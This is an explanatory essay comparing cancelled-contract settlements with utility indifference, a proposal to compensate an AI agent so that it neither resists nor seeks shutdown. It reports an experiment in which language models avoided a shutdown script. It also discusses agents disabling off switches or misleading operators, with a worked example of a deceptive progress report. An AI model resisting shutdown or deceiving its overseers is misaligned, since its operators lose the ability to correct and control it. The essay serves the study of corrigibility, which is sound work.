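# Termination settlements and utility indifference: what cancelled contracts show about compensating an AI agent for shutdown

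## What are a termination settlement and utility indifference?

A termination settlement is the sum a buyer owes a contractor after cancelling a contract through no fault of the contractor. Utility indifference is a proposal from AI safety research to add a compensating term to an AI agent's objective, so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Settlements are routine in US government purchasing, whereas utility indifference is a theory about idealised agents, and the researchers who analysed it found serious gaps. In both cases, one party can order a halt, and compensation affects whether the other has a reason to resist.

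In an early American case, the Secretary of the Navy had ordered steam machinery from the Corliss Steam-Engine Company, but the Civil War ended before the company had finished, and the Navy no longer needed the machinery. On the advice of a board of naval officers, the Secretary suspended the work, then agreed with the company on a sum for the work already done. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that he had the authority to do this and that the settlement bound the government.

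*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a recent experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and, partway through, warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, managed to keep answering in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply with the shutdown nearly eliminated this behavior in two of the three. The experimenters had offered the models nothing in exchange for stopping, and it is not obvious what such an offer would consist of.

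### Termination for convenience

US procurement law calls a no-fault cancellation a "termination for convenience". The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience*, a 2015 guide for members of Congress and their staff, describes it as the government's right to end all or part of the work before the contract expires, when doing so is in its interest. The contracting officer, who handles the contract for the agency, makes the decision. Under the standard clause for fixed-price work, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the officer need only determine that termination serves the government's interest and deliver a notice of how much of the work ends and when.

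Courts and boards of contract appeals have read "the Government's interest" broadly. They have accepted cancellations when the agency no longer needed the goods, preferred to do the work in-house, or had fallen out with the contractor, and when the work was proving impossible or too expensive. GAO's *What Happens When a Government Contract is Terminated?* (2025), a short explainer from Congress's audit office, cites cancelled contracts for ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic and packaged meals after the Gulf War. Agencies reported terminating nearly 40,000 contracts in fiscal year 2024, but that count includes contracts terminated because the contractor failed to perform.

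GAO points out that a federal contractor has no matching right to cancel for its own convenience. Private companies write similar clauses into contracts with each other to keep some flexibility over quantities and cap what they might owe.

A contractor signs such a clause partly because it has little choice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most purchasing by the executive branch, requires agencies to include the clause, and courts have generally read the right to cancel into contracts that leave it out. But the contractor also gets a settlement in return. If one side could walk away at any moment and owe nothing, there would arguably be no binding contract, because each party has to take on some burden (lawyers call this "consideration"). The Congressional Research Service adds that suppliers would regard unpaid cancellation as unfair and that some would stop dealing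 with the government, which could then pay higher prices for worse goods.

Lawmakers and judges justify the settlement rules for these reasons, not as a way to stop contractors from fighting a cancellation, though settlements may well have that side effect. The purpose of utility indifference, by contrast, is to stop an AI agent from resisting shutdown.

Cancelling in this way is not a breach, because the contract gives the government the right to stop. The contractor therefore cannot normally claim the profit it would have made on the rest of the job. The exceptions are narrow. Courts have found a breach where the government signed a contract already intending to cancel it, and where it invoked the clause after the contract had expired. A contractor who alleges bad faith more generally must meet a very demanding standard of proof.

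Once the notice arrives, the contractor must stop the cancelled work, place no new subcontracts for it, end the existing ones and protect any property in which the government has an interest. The clause requires this "regardless of any delay in determining or adjusting any amounts due", so the contractor cannot wait for a settlement before stopping. *FAR Overhaul*, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's plain-language rewrite of the rules, also lists a duty to report at once any special circumstances that prevent the contractor from stopping. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, would shorten the deadlines for settlement claims while keeping the right to terminate and the principle of fair compensation.

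### What a cancelled party loses

There is more than one way to measure the loss. In a hypothetical example, a builder agrees to do a job for $1,000,000 and expects to spend $800,000 on it. The buyer cancels halfway through, when the builder has spent $400,000 and received nothing.

Expectation damages put the injured party where full performance would have put it. For the builder that is $600,000, the money already spent plus the whole $200,000 profit. Reliance damages refund what the injured party spent because of the contract, which here is $400,000. Anticipatory profit is the profit the contractor would have earned on the work that the cancellation prevented. Here it is $100,000, for the unbuilt half.

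A termination settlement usually covers costs and some profit on the work done, but not anticipatory profit on the rest. Not counting the expense of winding up the job, the builder could hope for about $500,000, which is better than a refund but worse than finishing the job.

### The shutdown problem

Asking the same question about an AI agent requires a way to describe what the agent stands to lose. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a utility function, the standard tool of decision theory, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If finishing a task counts for 10 and failing counts for 0, an action with an 80 percent chance of success has an expected utility of 8. The agents in the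 paper always take the action with the highest expected utility.

For an agent like this, shutdown is by default a loss, even if the agent has no fear of death or any other feeling, because a stopped agent usually scores lower on its own objective than a running one. Its best available action can therefore be to disable the off switch or talk the operators out of using it. Soares and colleagues hold that this is true for almost any utility function. Thorstad thinks the usual argument needs further assumptions before it supports the larger fears about AI catastrophe, since an agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may favour accepting shutdown. The dispute is about how often the incentive will arise and how strong it will be, but an agent whose objective does favour carrying on still poses the design problem.

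Soares and colleagues study it in a model with three steps. The agent acts; the operators either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes which; the agent acts again. The operators have a normal objective, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want, and a shutdown objective, which rewards stopping. The task is to combine these into one utility function that meets five requirements:

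1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the operators press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause anyone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the normal objective.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that satisfied all five. They treat the button as a simple case of corrigibility, an agent's broader disposition to tolerate or assist correction by its operators.

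Later writers have shortened the list. Under Elliott Thornley's 2024 version, the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because he does not assume that it would be bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right for that case, but the ban is aimed at an agent that seeks shutdown because stopping scores better than working.

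Some of the five requirements resemble terms in the termination clause. The contractor too must stop on notice, and it must end its subcontracts as well as its own work. Procurement rules also address what it means to stop in the middle of a physical job, a question Soares and colleagues leave open. Their example is an agent that has begun to construct a building. If it drops control of its heavy machinery as soon as it gets the signal, it may endanger people nearby, and if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. The contractor's duties to protect property and report obstacles are a workable answer for people, who can fill in the rest with common sense.

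The two sets of demands work very differently, however. The clause imposes duties that courts can enforce. Soares and colleagues want the agent to have no incentive to misbehave, and they are sceptical of simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. They argue that an agent that still gains from staying on would look for ways to influence its operators that the penalties don't cover. Even if it found none, the operators would have built a machine that tries to get around them.

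### Indifference, and how exact it has to be

Another approach is to compensate a party so that stopping and carrying on are worth the same to it, which leaves it no reason to influence which of them happens. Soares and colleagues arrive at this idea by examining why simple combinations of the two objectives fail. Roughly, the agent steers towards whichever case, button pressed or not pressed, it expects to contain more utility. Utility indifference removes that difference by adding a correction term to the shutdown objective. A settlement of exactly $600,000 would likewise make the builder indifferent between stopping and carrying on.

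A termination settlement and utility indifference are alike in their effect on incentives. Soares and colleagues do not discuss contracts, so the parallel is an inference from comparing the two calculations. It does not require that an AI agent own money or suffer when it loses something. The agent's "compensation" is a number in the function that ranks its actions, not money it can receive or spend. The number has no fixed unit, since multiplying every value in a utility function by ten leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

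Fault also affects the two kinds of compensation differently. A contractor that loses its contract through its own failure gets much less, and may owe the government the extra cost of buying elsewhere. The correction term compensates an agent even when operators shut it down for misbehaving, which will often be their reason. This makes sense if the only purpose of compensation is to leave the agent with nothing to gain from the operators' decision, rather than to give it what it deserves, because resistance from a misbehaving agent would matter most.

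Real settlements only approximate fair compensation, which the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.201 General* describes as a matter of judgment that "cannot be measured exactly". A contractor is at best roughly indifferent, meaning that the gap between settling and finishing is too small to repay the cost of influencing the decision. With a $500,000 settlement, the builder is $100,000 worse off than if it had finished the job. If there is a 50% chance of cancellation, a lobbying campaign certain to prevent it is worth $50,000 to the builder. The builder therefore has a financial reason to lobby if the campaign costs $10,000, but not if it costs $80,000.

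Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that compensation close to the exact value may be enough to prevent manipulation if the agent would lose a lot by manipulating. The less it would lose, the closer the value has to be. A construction company that wants to save its contract needs lawyers, lobbyists and time, and it risks its standing with a customer it hopes to work for again. An AI agent may need only to word a progress report a little differently, which would barely set back its normal objective, so even a small error in the compensation could be worth exploiting.

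## How is a cancelled contractor's payment calculated?

When the US government cancels a fixed-price contract, the settlement covers the contractor's costs and a profit on the work done, but no anticipatory profit. The Federal Acquisition Regulation gives the general principles in *Subpart 49.2* (2026) and the formula in *52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the clause that agencies copy into the contract. Separate rules apply to commercial products and services, and to contracts that reimburse costs instead of fixing a price.

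Under the FAR's *Part 49* (2026), the termination contracting officer, who is in charge of the settlement, should negotiate a total with the contractor and may use the formula to impose one only if they cannot agree. They can settle on a lump sum without separating cost from profit, and they can estimate costs. The FAR calls business judgment, rather than strict accounting, "the heart of a settlement". But both sides know roughly what the formula would produce, so a negotiated figure probably won't be very far from it.

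### From costs to a settlement

If the talks fail, the officer works through the clause roughly as follows.

1. The government pays the contract price for finished goods that it has accepted and not yet paid for.
2. It reimburses the cost of the cancelled work, including start-up costs and preparations, along with what the contractor pays to settle with its subcontractors.
3. It adds a "fair and reasonable" profit on the contractor's own costs of doing the work.
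4. It pays the reasonable expense of settling, such as accountants and lawyers to prepare the claim and storage for leftover materials. These expenses earn no profit.
5. It subtracts advances it has already paid, any claim it has against the contractor under the contract, and the value of materials that the contractor keeps or sells.

A half-finished building does not count as finished goods, even if the government has accepted the work in place. A builder that loses its whole contract therefore claims its costs.

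In units of $10,000, the half-finished job from the earlier example has a price of 100 and an expected total cost of 80, of which the builder has spent 40. The expected profit of 20 is 25% of the expected cost. If the officer allows the same rate on the 40 already spent, the settlement is 50, which leaves the builder a profit of 10 instead of the 20 it would have made by finishing the job. If winding-up expenses come to 3, the government pays 53 and the builder has spent 43, so the builder still keeps 10.

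The 25% is an assumption, because the officer may use any reasonable method to set the profit. The FAR lists nine factors to consider, including the rate the contractor would have earned on the finished contract and the rate both sides had in mind when they negotiated it, which both point to 25% here. But the officer also has to weigh the difficulty of the work done so far, the contractor's efficiency, the capital it used, and the risk it took on. An officer who thought the builder had done the easy half first might allow only 15%, which would cut the profit to 6.

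The contractor also earns no profit on anything a subcontractor has not delivered by the termination date, even if it is nearly finished. If the builder had spent 8 of its 40 on undelivered steelwork, a 25% profit would apply only to the other 32 and come to 8.

The contractor's payment, excluding settlement expenses, also cannot exceed the contract price minus what the government has already paid. This ceiling will seldom matter if the officer uses the contract's own profit rate. A builder that has spent 76 of its expected 80 would be due 95 at the contract's rate of 25%, which is below the price of 100. At 35%, it would be due 102.6, which the ceiling would reduce to 100.

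An agency can cancel part of a contract and keep the rest. The contractor then gets a settlement for the cancelled part. The Congressional Research Service explains that the contractor may also be entitled to a higher price for what remains, because deleting some of the work can make the rest more expensive. Suppose a manufacturer has spent 20 on a workshop to build ten machines. The workshop costs 2 per machine, but 4 per machine if the agency cancels five of them. The officer has to make sure that the contractor does not recover the same cost in both the settlement and the new price.

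### When the contractor is indifferent

The builder's expectation damages are 60, which is the price minus the 40 it no longer has to spend. The settlement of 50 is 10 less than that.

However, cancellation also frees the builder's staff and machinery. If the builder uses them to earn a profit of 10 on another job in the time this one would have taken, it still ends up with 20 and is indifferent between cancellation and completion. If they sit idle, the builder is 10 worse off. If it earns 15 from the other job, it is 5 better off.

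The other job makes up for the lost profit only if the builder couldn't have taken it without the cancellation. A firm with spare crews could have done both jobs, so the profit on the second doesn't replace what it lost on the first. The same settlement can therefore give one contractor a reason to fight a cancellation and another a reason to welcome it, depending on how busy they are.

Full compensation also depends on what the contractor earns from other work. If the builder earns a replacement profit of 10, a payment of only 50 leaves it as well off as full performance would have. Excluding anticipatory profit therefore compensates a contractor accurately if it quickly finds equally profitable work and too little if it doesn't, but the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

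### A contract that was heading for a loss

Now suppose the builder bid too low. The price is still 100, but the whole job will cost 125, and the builder has spent 50 when the buyer cancels. Finishing would cost another 75 and leave the builder with a loss of 25.

The officer may not allow any profit on a contract like this. The FAR also requires the officer to reduce the reimbursed costs by multiplying them by the ratio of the contract price to the total expected cost. Here the ratio is 100 to 125, or 0.8, so the builder receives 40 for the 50 it has spent. It loses 10 instead of the 25 it would have lost by finishing the work, so cancellation leaves it 15 better off.

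The table compares the two contracts, on the assumption that the freed staff and machinery earn nothing elsewhere.

| | Profitable contract | Losing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 100 |
| Expected total cost | 80 | 125 |
| Spent before cancellation | 40 | 50 |
| Settlement | 50 | 40 |
| Contractor's result if cancelled | +10 | −10 |
| Contractor's result if completed | +20 | −25 |
| Effect of cancellation on the contractor | −10 | +15 |
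| Payment that would make it indifferent | 60 | 25 |

If the officer uses the contract's own profit rate, a single formula gives both settlements. Call the price P, the expected total cost C and the amount spent S. The settlement is S × P/C, so a contractor that has spent 40% of the expected cost gets 40% of the price. It therefore keeps 40% of the profit or loss it would have made by finishing.

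The contractor would be indifferent to cancellation if it were paid P − (C − S), the price less the cost it has avoided. This payment minus the settlement is (P − C) × (1 − S/C), the profit or loss on the unfinished part. The difference is positive for a profitable contract and negative for a losing one, and it shrinks towards zero as the work nears completion. Utility indifference is meant to eliminate this difference in both cases, so the losing builder would receive 25, half of what it has spent.

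The loss adjustment is a compromise between that and a plain refund. If the government repaid the 50, the builder would avoid its whole loss and gain 25 from the cancellation. The adjustment cuts the gain to 15.

The payment also depends on a forecast, since nobody knows exactly what the unfinished work would have cost. The officer has to allow for expected improvements in efficiency, so an expensive start does not prove that the whole job would have lost money. If the builder can persuade the officer that the remaining work would have cost 50 instead of 75, the expected total falls to 100, the ratio rises to 1 and the settlement rises from 40 to 50. A contractor with a profitable job also benefits from a low forecast, because it makes the profit rate look higher. The main deterrent to lying is that a settlement proposal counts as a claim under the federal false-claims laws.

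A contractor cannot insist that the government cancel a bad contract. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government has a duty to consider only its own interests, and it generally does nothing improper by declining to cancel as a favour to the contractor. When both sides want to stop, contracting officers are to arrange a "no-cost settlement" under the FAR, without a termination notice, if they know that the contractor will accept one, the government has supplied no property and neither side owes the other anything. A builder that faces a loss of 25 and has not yet spent any money would benefit from such a settlement, because it would avoid the loss.

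### Delay, and the rules now in force

Two versions of these rules are in use because President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in April 2025. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first published new text for each part as a "model deviation", and agencies had 30 days to adopt it in place of the official version, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). Virtually all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

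The rewritten *Part 49* of the FAR would not change either of the builder's settlements. It keeps the nine profit factors, the ban on anticipatory profit and the loss ratio in plainer language, and it reprints the 2012 clause. Where the official text lets negotiators compromise on their differences, the rewrite repeats a phrase about the contractor's preparations, apparently a copying error. The 2012 clause uses the profit rule and cost principles in effect on the date of the contract, so a later revision would not alter them for a contractor that has already signed.

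The FAR Council began turning the new text into permanent rules in June 2026. Wiley's running summary, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists two batches of proposed rules and no final ones. On November 9, White House budget official Eric Ueland said the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

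The proposal would keep the formula but cut the time for submitting a settlement proposal from a year to 90 days. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Proposes Shorter Deadlines for Contractors to Submit Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that a contractor that misses the deadline without having asked for an extension could not appeal the officer's decision. The same penalty applies today, but the longer deadline makes it easier to avoid.

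A delayed settlement is worth less because the government pays no interest on it, except sometimes after a successful appeal. If the builder borrows at 5% while it waits a year for its 50, the delay costs it 2.5, a quarter of its profit. Partial payments can reduce this loss. Once the contractor has submitted a proposal, the officer may advance up to 90% of most of its costs, but generally none of the profit.

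The proposed rule would also let officers decide whether a large claim needs an audit based on its risk, instead of making the audit mandatory. The White House budget office (OMB) supports this change and reports that the approach is already saving months on lower-risk settlements (OMB, 2026). But the shorter deadline could make the figures less accurate, because contractors would have to supply the same amount of information in less time. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) suggests that some would pad their claims with estimated or "protective" amounts to cover subcontractor disputes they had not had time to resolve.

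### When the government owes the lost profit after all

A contractor can recover anticipatory profit if the cancellation is a breach of contract, but only in the narrow circumstances described earlier, such as proven bad faith. The profitable builder could then seek ordinary damages of 60 instead of the settlement of 50.

Courts and boards of contract appeals have narrowed these circumstances further with a doctrine called "constructive termination". According to the Congressional Research Service, judges sometimes treat a government breach, after the fact, as a termination for convenience. They do this most often when an agency cancelled a contract over the contractor's supposed failures and cannot justify the accusation. They have also done it when an officer improperly repudiated a contract and when the government failed to make progress payments it owed. A contractor in this position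 gets the 50, even though the agency never invoked the convenience clause. Showing that the government was in the wrong is not enough to get 60.

A claim of bad faith is worth at most an extra 10 to the builder. With a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected value is 1, before legal fees. The builder has more to gain if the cancellation comes early. If it had spent only 4 of its expected 80, it would get a settlement of 5, whereas damages for breach would be 24.

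The builder with the losing contract has no reason to bring such a claim, because its damages for breach would be 25 and the ordinary settlement already gives it 40.

### Full compensation in UK private finance contracts

Under Britain's Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a private company raises the money to build something like a school or hospital, then maintains it for decades in return for regular payments from a public authority. If the authority chooses to cancel, it generally has to put the company in the position it would have been in if the contract had run its full course, according to *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress* (2024), guidance from NISTA, the UK government's infrastructure body. Under the standard contracts, the authority pays off the company's main loans, covers the costs of ending hedging arrangements, making staff redundant and breaking subcontracts, and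 pays the investors for their stake.

By the same standard, the profitable builder would get 60. NISTA expects voluntary terminations to cause fewer disputes than terminations for the company's default, because the authority pays out the lenders and shareholders, leaving less room to argue about the amounts. After a default, NISTA considers a dispute more likely if the payment is too small to repay most of the debt. This is officials' advice, not a measured result, and a company accused of default has other reasons to go to court. Still, the advice fits the theory that people who expect full payment have less reason to resist.

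Authorities seldom terminate voluntarily. They must pay the compensation and also cover the cost of running and repairing the building, so NISTA considers voluntary termination rarely good value for money. The authority also needs approval from its sponsoring department, which must get the Treasury's consent, as the law firm Ashfords notes in *PPP early termination*. HM Treasury's *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), a draft contract for the scheme that succeeded PFI, has separate compensation clauses for voluntary termination and for cancellation on an agreed "break point" date.

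Even a promise of full compensation leaves open how to value the investors' stake. The standard contracts use one of three measures: the originally forecast return on the money invested so far, the price the stake would sell for on the open market, or the value today of the payments the investors still expect, discounted at the forecast rate of return.

Suppose investors put in 100 and are forecast to receive a single payment of 121 after two years, a promised return of 10% a year. If the authority cancels after one year, they get 110 under the promised return to date. Discounting the future payment by 10% also gives 110, so the two measures agree as long as the project goes to plan. But if the project is doing well and the investors now expect 132, the discounted value is 120, and paying them 110 would leave them 10 short. If they now expect only 99, the discounted value is 90, and 110 would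 leave them 20 better off than if the contract had continued.

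## How does utility indifference calculate an AI agent's compensation?

Utility indifference compensates an AI agent for the difference between what it expects to achieve if it carries on and if it shuts down. The agent makes both forecasts itself, so nobody has to negotiate the amount. Researchers have published several versions since 2010, which differ mainly in what they count as "carrying on". That choice can change the compensation considerably.

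### The original version

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts with a person ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the explosives or the person first. It would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding in its plan. But the designers can't set that value themselves because they don't know how much the AI values the plan, and if they did, they could remove its motive for the plan directly.

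Armstrong's solution is to make the AI indifferent to a random event that determines whether the explosives go off. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same idea with an off button that sends a signal along a wire. A random physical process on the wire either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers can make a block extremely unlikely, so the button works in practice. But because a block is still possible, the agent can compare being shut down with surviving in the same situation.

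The calculation has three steps.

1. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the random event.
2. Within each group, find the average utility of the worlds where the signal is blocked and of the worlds where it gets through, weighted by probability.
3. Add the difference to the utility of every world in the group where the signal gets through.

In Armstrong's notation, a shutdown world's new utility is v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀), where u is its old utility, U(E₁) is the average utility of the shutdown worlds in its group, and U(E₀) is the average utility of the worlds where the agent survives.

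Suppose the agent has made good progress on its task and expects a utility of 10 if the signal is blocked. If the signal gets through, the agent will end up with either 3 or 1, with equal probability, for an average of 2. The third step adds 8 to both outcomes, making them 11 and 9, with an average of 10. If the agent had made poor progress, it might expect 4 if the signal is blocked and 1 if it gets through, and the adjustment would be only 3. The compensation for shutdown therefore depends on the agent's progress, just as the settlement for a cancelled contract depends on the stage at which the buyer cancels.

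Since the averages match in every group, the agent has no reason before the event to care how likely the signal is to get through. It still prefers the better shutdown outcome to the worse one by the same margin of 2.

The designers change the value of shutdown to match the value of surviving. If they did the reverse, the agent would act as if the shutdown signal always got through.

Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement as the random event, because its probability stays the same whatever the agent learns. If the event depended on something merely unknown, such as a future share price, the agent might work out in advance that a block was impossible. It would then have to average over worlds with total probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

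Human designers also cannot sort every possible world into groups. Armstrong shows that they could start with broad groups and let the AI divide them more finely later without invalidating the earlier calculations, but warns that delegating this work to the AI could be dangerous.

Utility indifference changes only what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate, although until the signal arrives the agent behaves much as if it thought shutdown were impossible. Convincing the agent that nobody will ever press the button sounds simpler, but Armstrong rejects this in the 2015 paper because that condition is hard to define in basic terms and because false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable AI.

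### The correction term

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to their model, in which the operators may press a shutdown button between the agent's two actions. They do without the random event on the wire and compare the cases where the operators press the button with the cases where they don't. If the agent's first action is a, its utility is:

- U_N, the normal objective, if the operators do not press the button;
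- U_S + f(a), the shutdown objective plus a correction term, if they do.

The correction term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first part is the average score the agent expects on its normal objective, after action a, if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues call it a bonus, and it removes the reason to prevent shutdown. The second part, which they call a penalty, deducts what the agent expects to score on the shutdown objective anyway. This removes the reason to cause shutdown.

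The correction must depend on what the agent has done, because a fixed amount would soon be wrong. For example, an agent that started out indifferent and then won the lottery could achieve much more by carrying on, so it would again have a reason to resist shutdown. In a longer interaction, the designers would need a bonus and a penalty for every possible sequence of actions and observations.

A short proof shows why the agent gains nothing by making shutdown more or less likely. Let p be the probability that the operators press the button after action a. The agent's expected utility is

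(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a] + p × (E[U_S | press; a] + f(a))

Substituting the definition of f(a) cancels the shutdown objective and leaves

(1 − p) × E[U_N | no press; a] + p × E[U_N | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The probability p no longer appears in the expression. In a hypothetical example, an agent can either report its progress honestly or mislead its operators. Misleading them takes some effort but makes them less likely to shut it down.

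| | Honest report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown | 50% | 10% |
| Expected score on the normal objective if it carries on | 10 | 9 |
| Expected score on the shutdown objective if it stops | 3 | 3 |
| Expected utility without a correction | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Correction term | 7 | 6 |
| Expected utility with the correction | 10 | 9 |

Without the correction, the agent scores higher by misleading the operators. The correction removes that gain, so the effort of misleading them would only lower its score by 1, and the agent reports honestly. It would do so even if the effort lowered its score by only 0.001. However, the proof covers only how likely shutdown is. An action that changes which situations end in shutdown can still change the average score in the cases where the agent keeps running.

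The correction also does not change how the agent behaves after the button press. By then the agent has already taken its first action, so f(a) is fixed and the agent receives it whatever it does next. If stopping scores 3 on the shutdown objective and carrying on scores 0, a correction of 7 raises these scores to 10 and 7, and the agent still stops.

Because f(a) doesn't affect the agent's second action, one can predict that action first and then calculate the correction, f(a). This order avoids an apparent circularity, since calculating f(a) requires predicting the second action, which depends on the agent's utility, which includes f(a). Carey and Everitt (2023) set out the method as an algorithm in this order in *Human Control* and call the correction a "compensatory reward".

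Carey and Everitt also prove that, given a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the method produces an agent that obeys the shutdown instructions it actually receives, under four conditions. The agent must always give some probability to both a press and no press. It must still be able to shut down, whatever it did earlier. Stopping must not do harm. And an indifferent agent must leave its operators able to recognise when they need to shut it down. This last condition is a lot to assume, since compensation removes a reason to mislead people without giving the agent any reason to inform them.

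### Where the comparison starts

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) summarizes the principle as giving the agent the reward it estimates it would have received if it had not shut down. But this does not specify the point from which the agent should make the estimate.

Carey considers an agent that can be shut down only in certain states and may be able to take a detour around them. In what Carey calls a "very naive" version of utility indifference, the compensation equals what the agent would expect to earn after arriving in such a state. The agent then gains nothing by disobeying a shutdown order there, but it may still have a reason to avoid the state. Suppose it expects 10 if it arrives and carries on. It will accept the risk of shutdown if the detour is worth 9.9, but it will take the detour if that is worth 10.1, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to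 another use.

The designers could raise the compensation to match what the agent would earn by avoiding shutdown. But if they keep the agent exactly indifferent, its options will often be tied, and the theory no longer predicts which it will choose. Carey considers having the agent defer to a human whenever there is a tie, but finds that it would then defer whenever its actions could change the probability of shutdown. This would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy, and Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

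### Switching to a new objective

In the blog post *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong explains how operators can compensate an agent when they change its task instead of stopping it. In one example, a donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and believes the same money would do a tenth as much good at Oxfam. To persuade the donor to switch to Oxfam, someone would have to give the malaria charity £9 a day, because the donor values the Oxfam donation at £1. Similarly, a person who changes jobs needs compensation only for the difference in value between the two jobs. If designers control an agent's utility function, they can give it the compensation as utility.

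The deduction has to use the new objective's scale. Armstrong's first formula instead deducted the value of the new situation according to the old objective, which can fail when the two objectives differ only by a constant. Suppose the new objective is the old one with 10 subtracted from every score. The agent would behave identically under both, so the formula would give it no compensation, yet its score would fall by 10. It would therefore resist a change that made no practical difference. Deducting the expected score on the new objective fixes this, because that score is 10 lower, which raises the compensation by 10 and offsets the fall.

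With the corrected formula, each change of objective leaves the agent's expected utility the same. Operators can therefore change its objective repeatedly, adding a new correction each time. An agent that knows it will soon switch to one of two new objectives also has no reason to steer towards either of them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. When the operators replace the reward function R with R′, the agent receives a single "corrective reward":

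C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward function, R, and V(R′) is what it expects to get under the new one, R′. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the agent will act optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

In the example, a robot at a concert venue gives wristbands at the entrance to people who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half of the customers are old enough, and the robot can guess correctly from their appearance two-thirds of the time. It loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans check one customer in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if they find that it made a mistake.

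If the robot maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns it an average of 0.99 per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by appearance. A customer with a wristband is worth 1 to the robot at the bar, but the corrective reward deducts 1 when the robot changes jobs, so only the entrance reward affects its choice of who gets a wristband. The entrance penalties average 1/200 per customer if it gives everyone a wristband and 1/300 if it goes by appearance, so it goes by appearance.

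Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to preserve it. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which would give the agent a small incentive to keep the correction while probably leaving its other behaviour the same.

### Why some learning agents need no correction

Another post by Armstrong, *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, applies the same formula to cases where the operators override an agent's actions without changing its reward function. The correction is the reward the agent expects from following its own policy (its rule for choosing actions) minus the reward it expects from following the policy the operators impose. For some learning algorithms, this difference is zero.

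Suppose a robot regularly passes through a doorway. The best thing it can do from there is worth 10, but the operators often stop it in the doorway, which is worth 0. The Sarsa algorithm updates its estimates using the action that actually comes next. Each interruption therefore lowers its estimate of the value of entering the doorway, and the robot may learn to stay away. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it, so its estimate stays at 10 despite the interruptions and needs no correction.

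The correction for Sarsa is the difference between the two actions' values, multiplied by the learning rate and the discount factor the agent applies to future rewards. If the values differ by 10, the learning rate is 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9, each interruption requires a correction of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9. With this correction, Sarsa learns as if the interruption hadn't happened.

The correction can be zero even if the agent has not understood and accepted the prospect of shutdown. Arbital's online encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* attributes this result to Q-learning's assumption that the agent will always take the best action, which leaves it unable to anticipate an interruption. A more general AI would probably be able to anticipate one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and describes what they learn in the long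 run, not how any deployed agent will behave. It lists building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

### Contract damages as a correction term

The correction term has the same structure as expectation damages, although the comparison doesn't appear in any of these works. Armstrong's example of changing jobs comes closest. The builder with the profitable contract has spent $400,000 and would have made a $200,000 profit by finishing.

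| Utility indifference | Cancelled contract | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the normal objective if the agent carries on | Result of finishing the job | 20 |
| Expected score on the shutdown objective if it stops | Result of stopping, before any payment | −40 |
| Correction term | Payment that makes the builder indifferent | 20 − (−40) = 60 |

The bonus corresponds to the result the builder loses through the cancellation. The penalty corresponds to the builder's position after it has stopped, before any payment. That position is negative here, so subtracting it increases the payment. Profit from a replacement job makes the position less negative, which reduces the payment.

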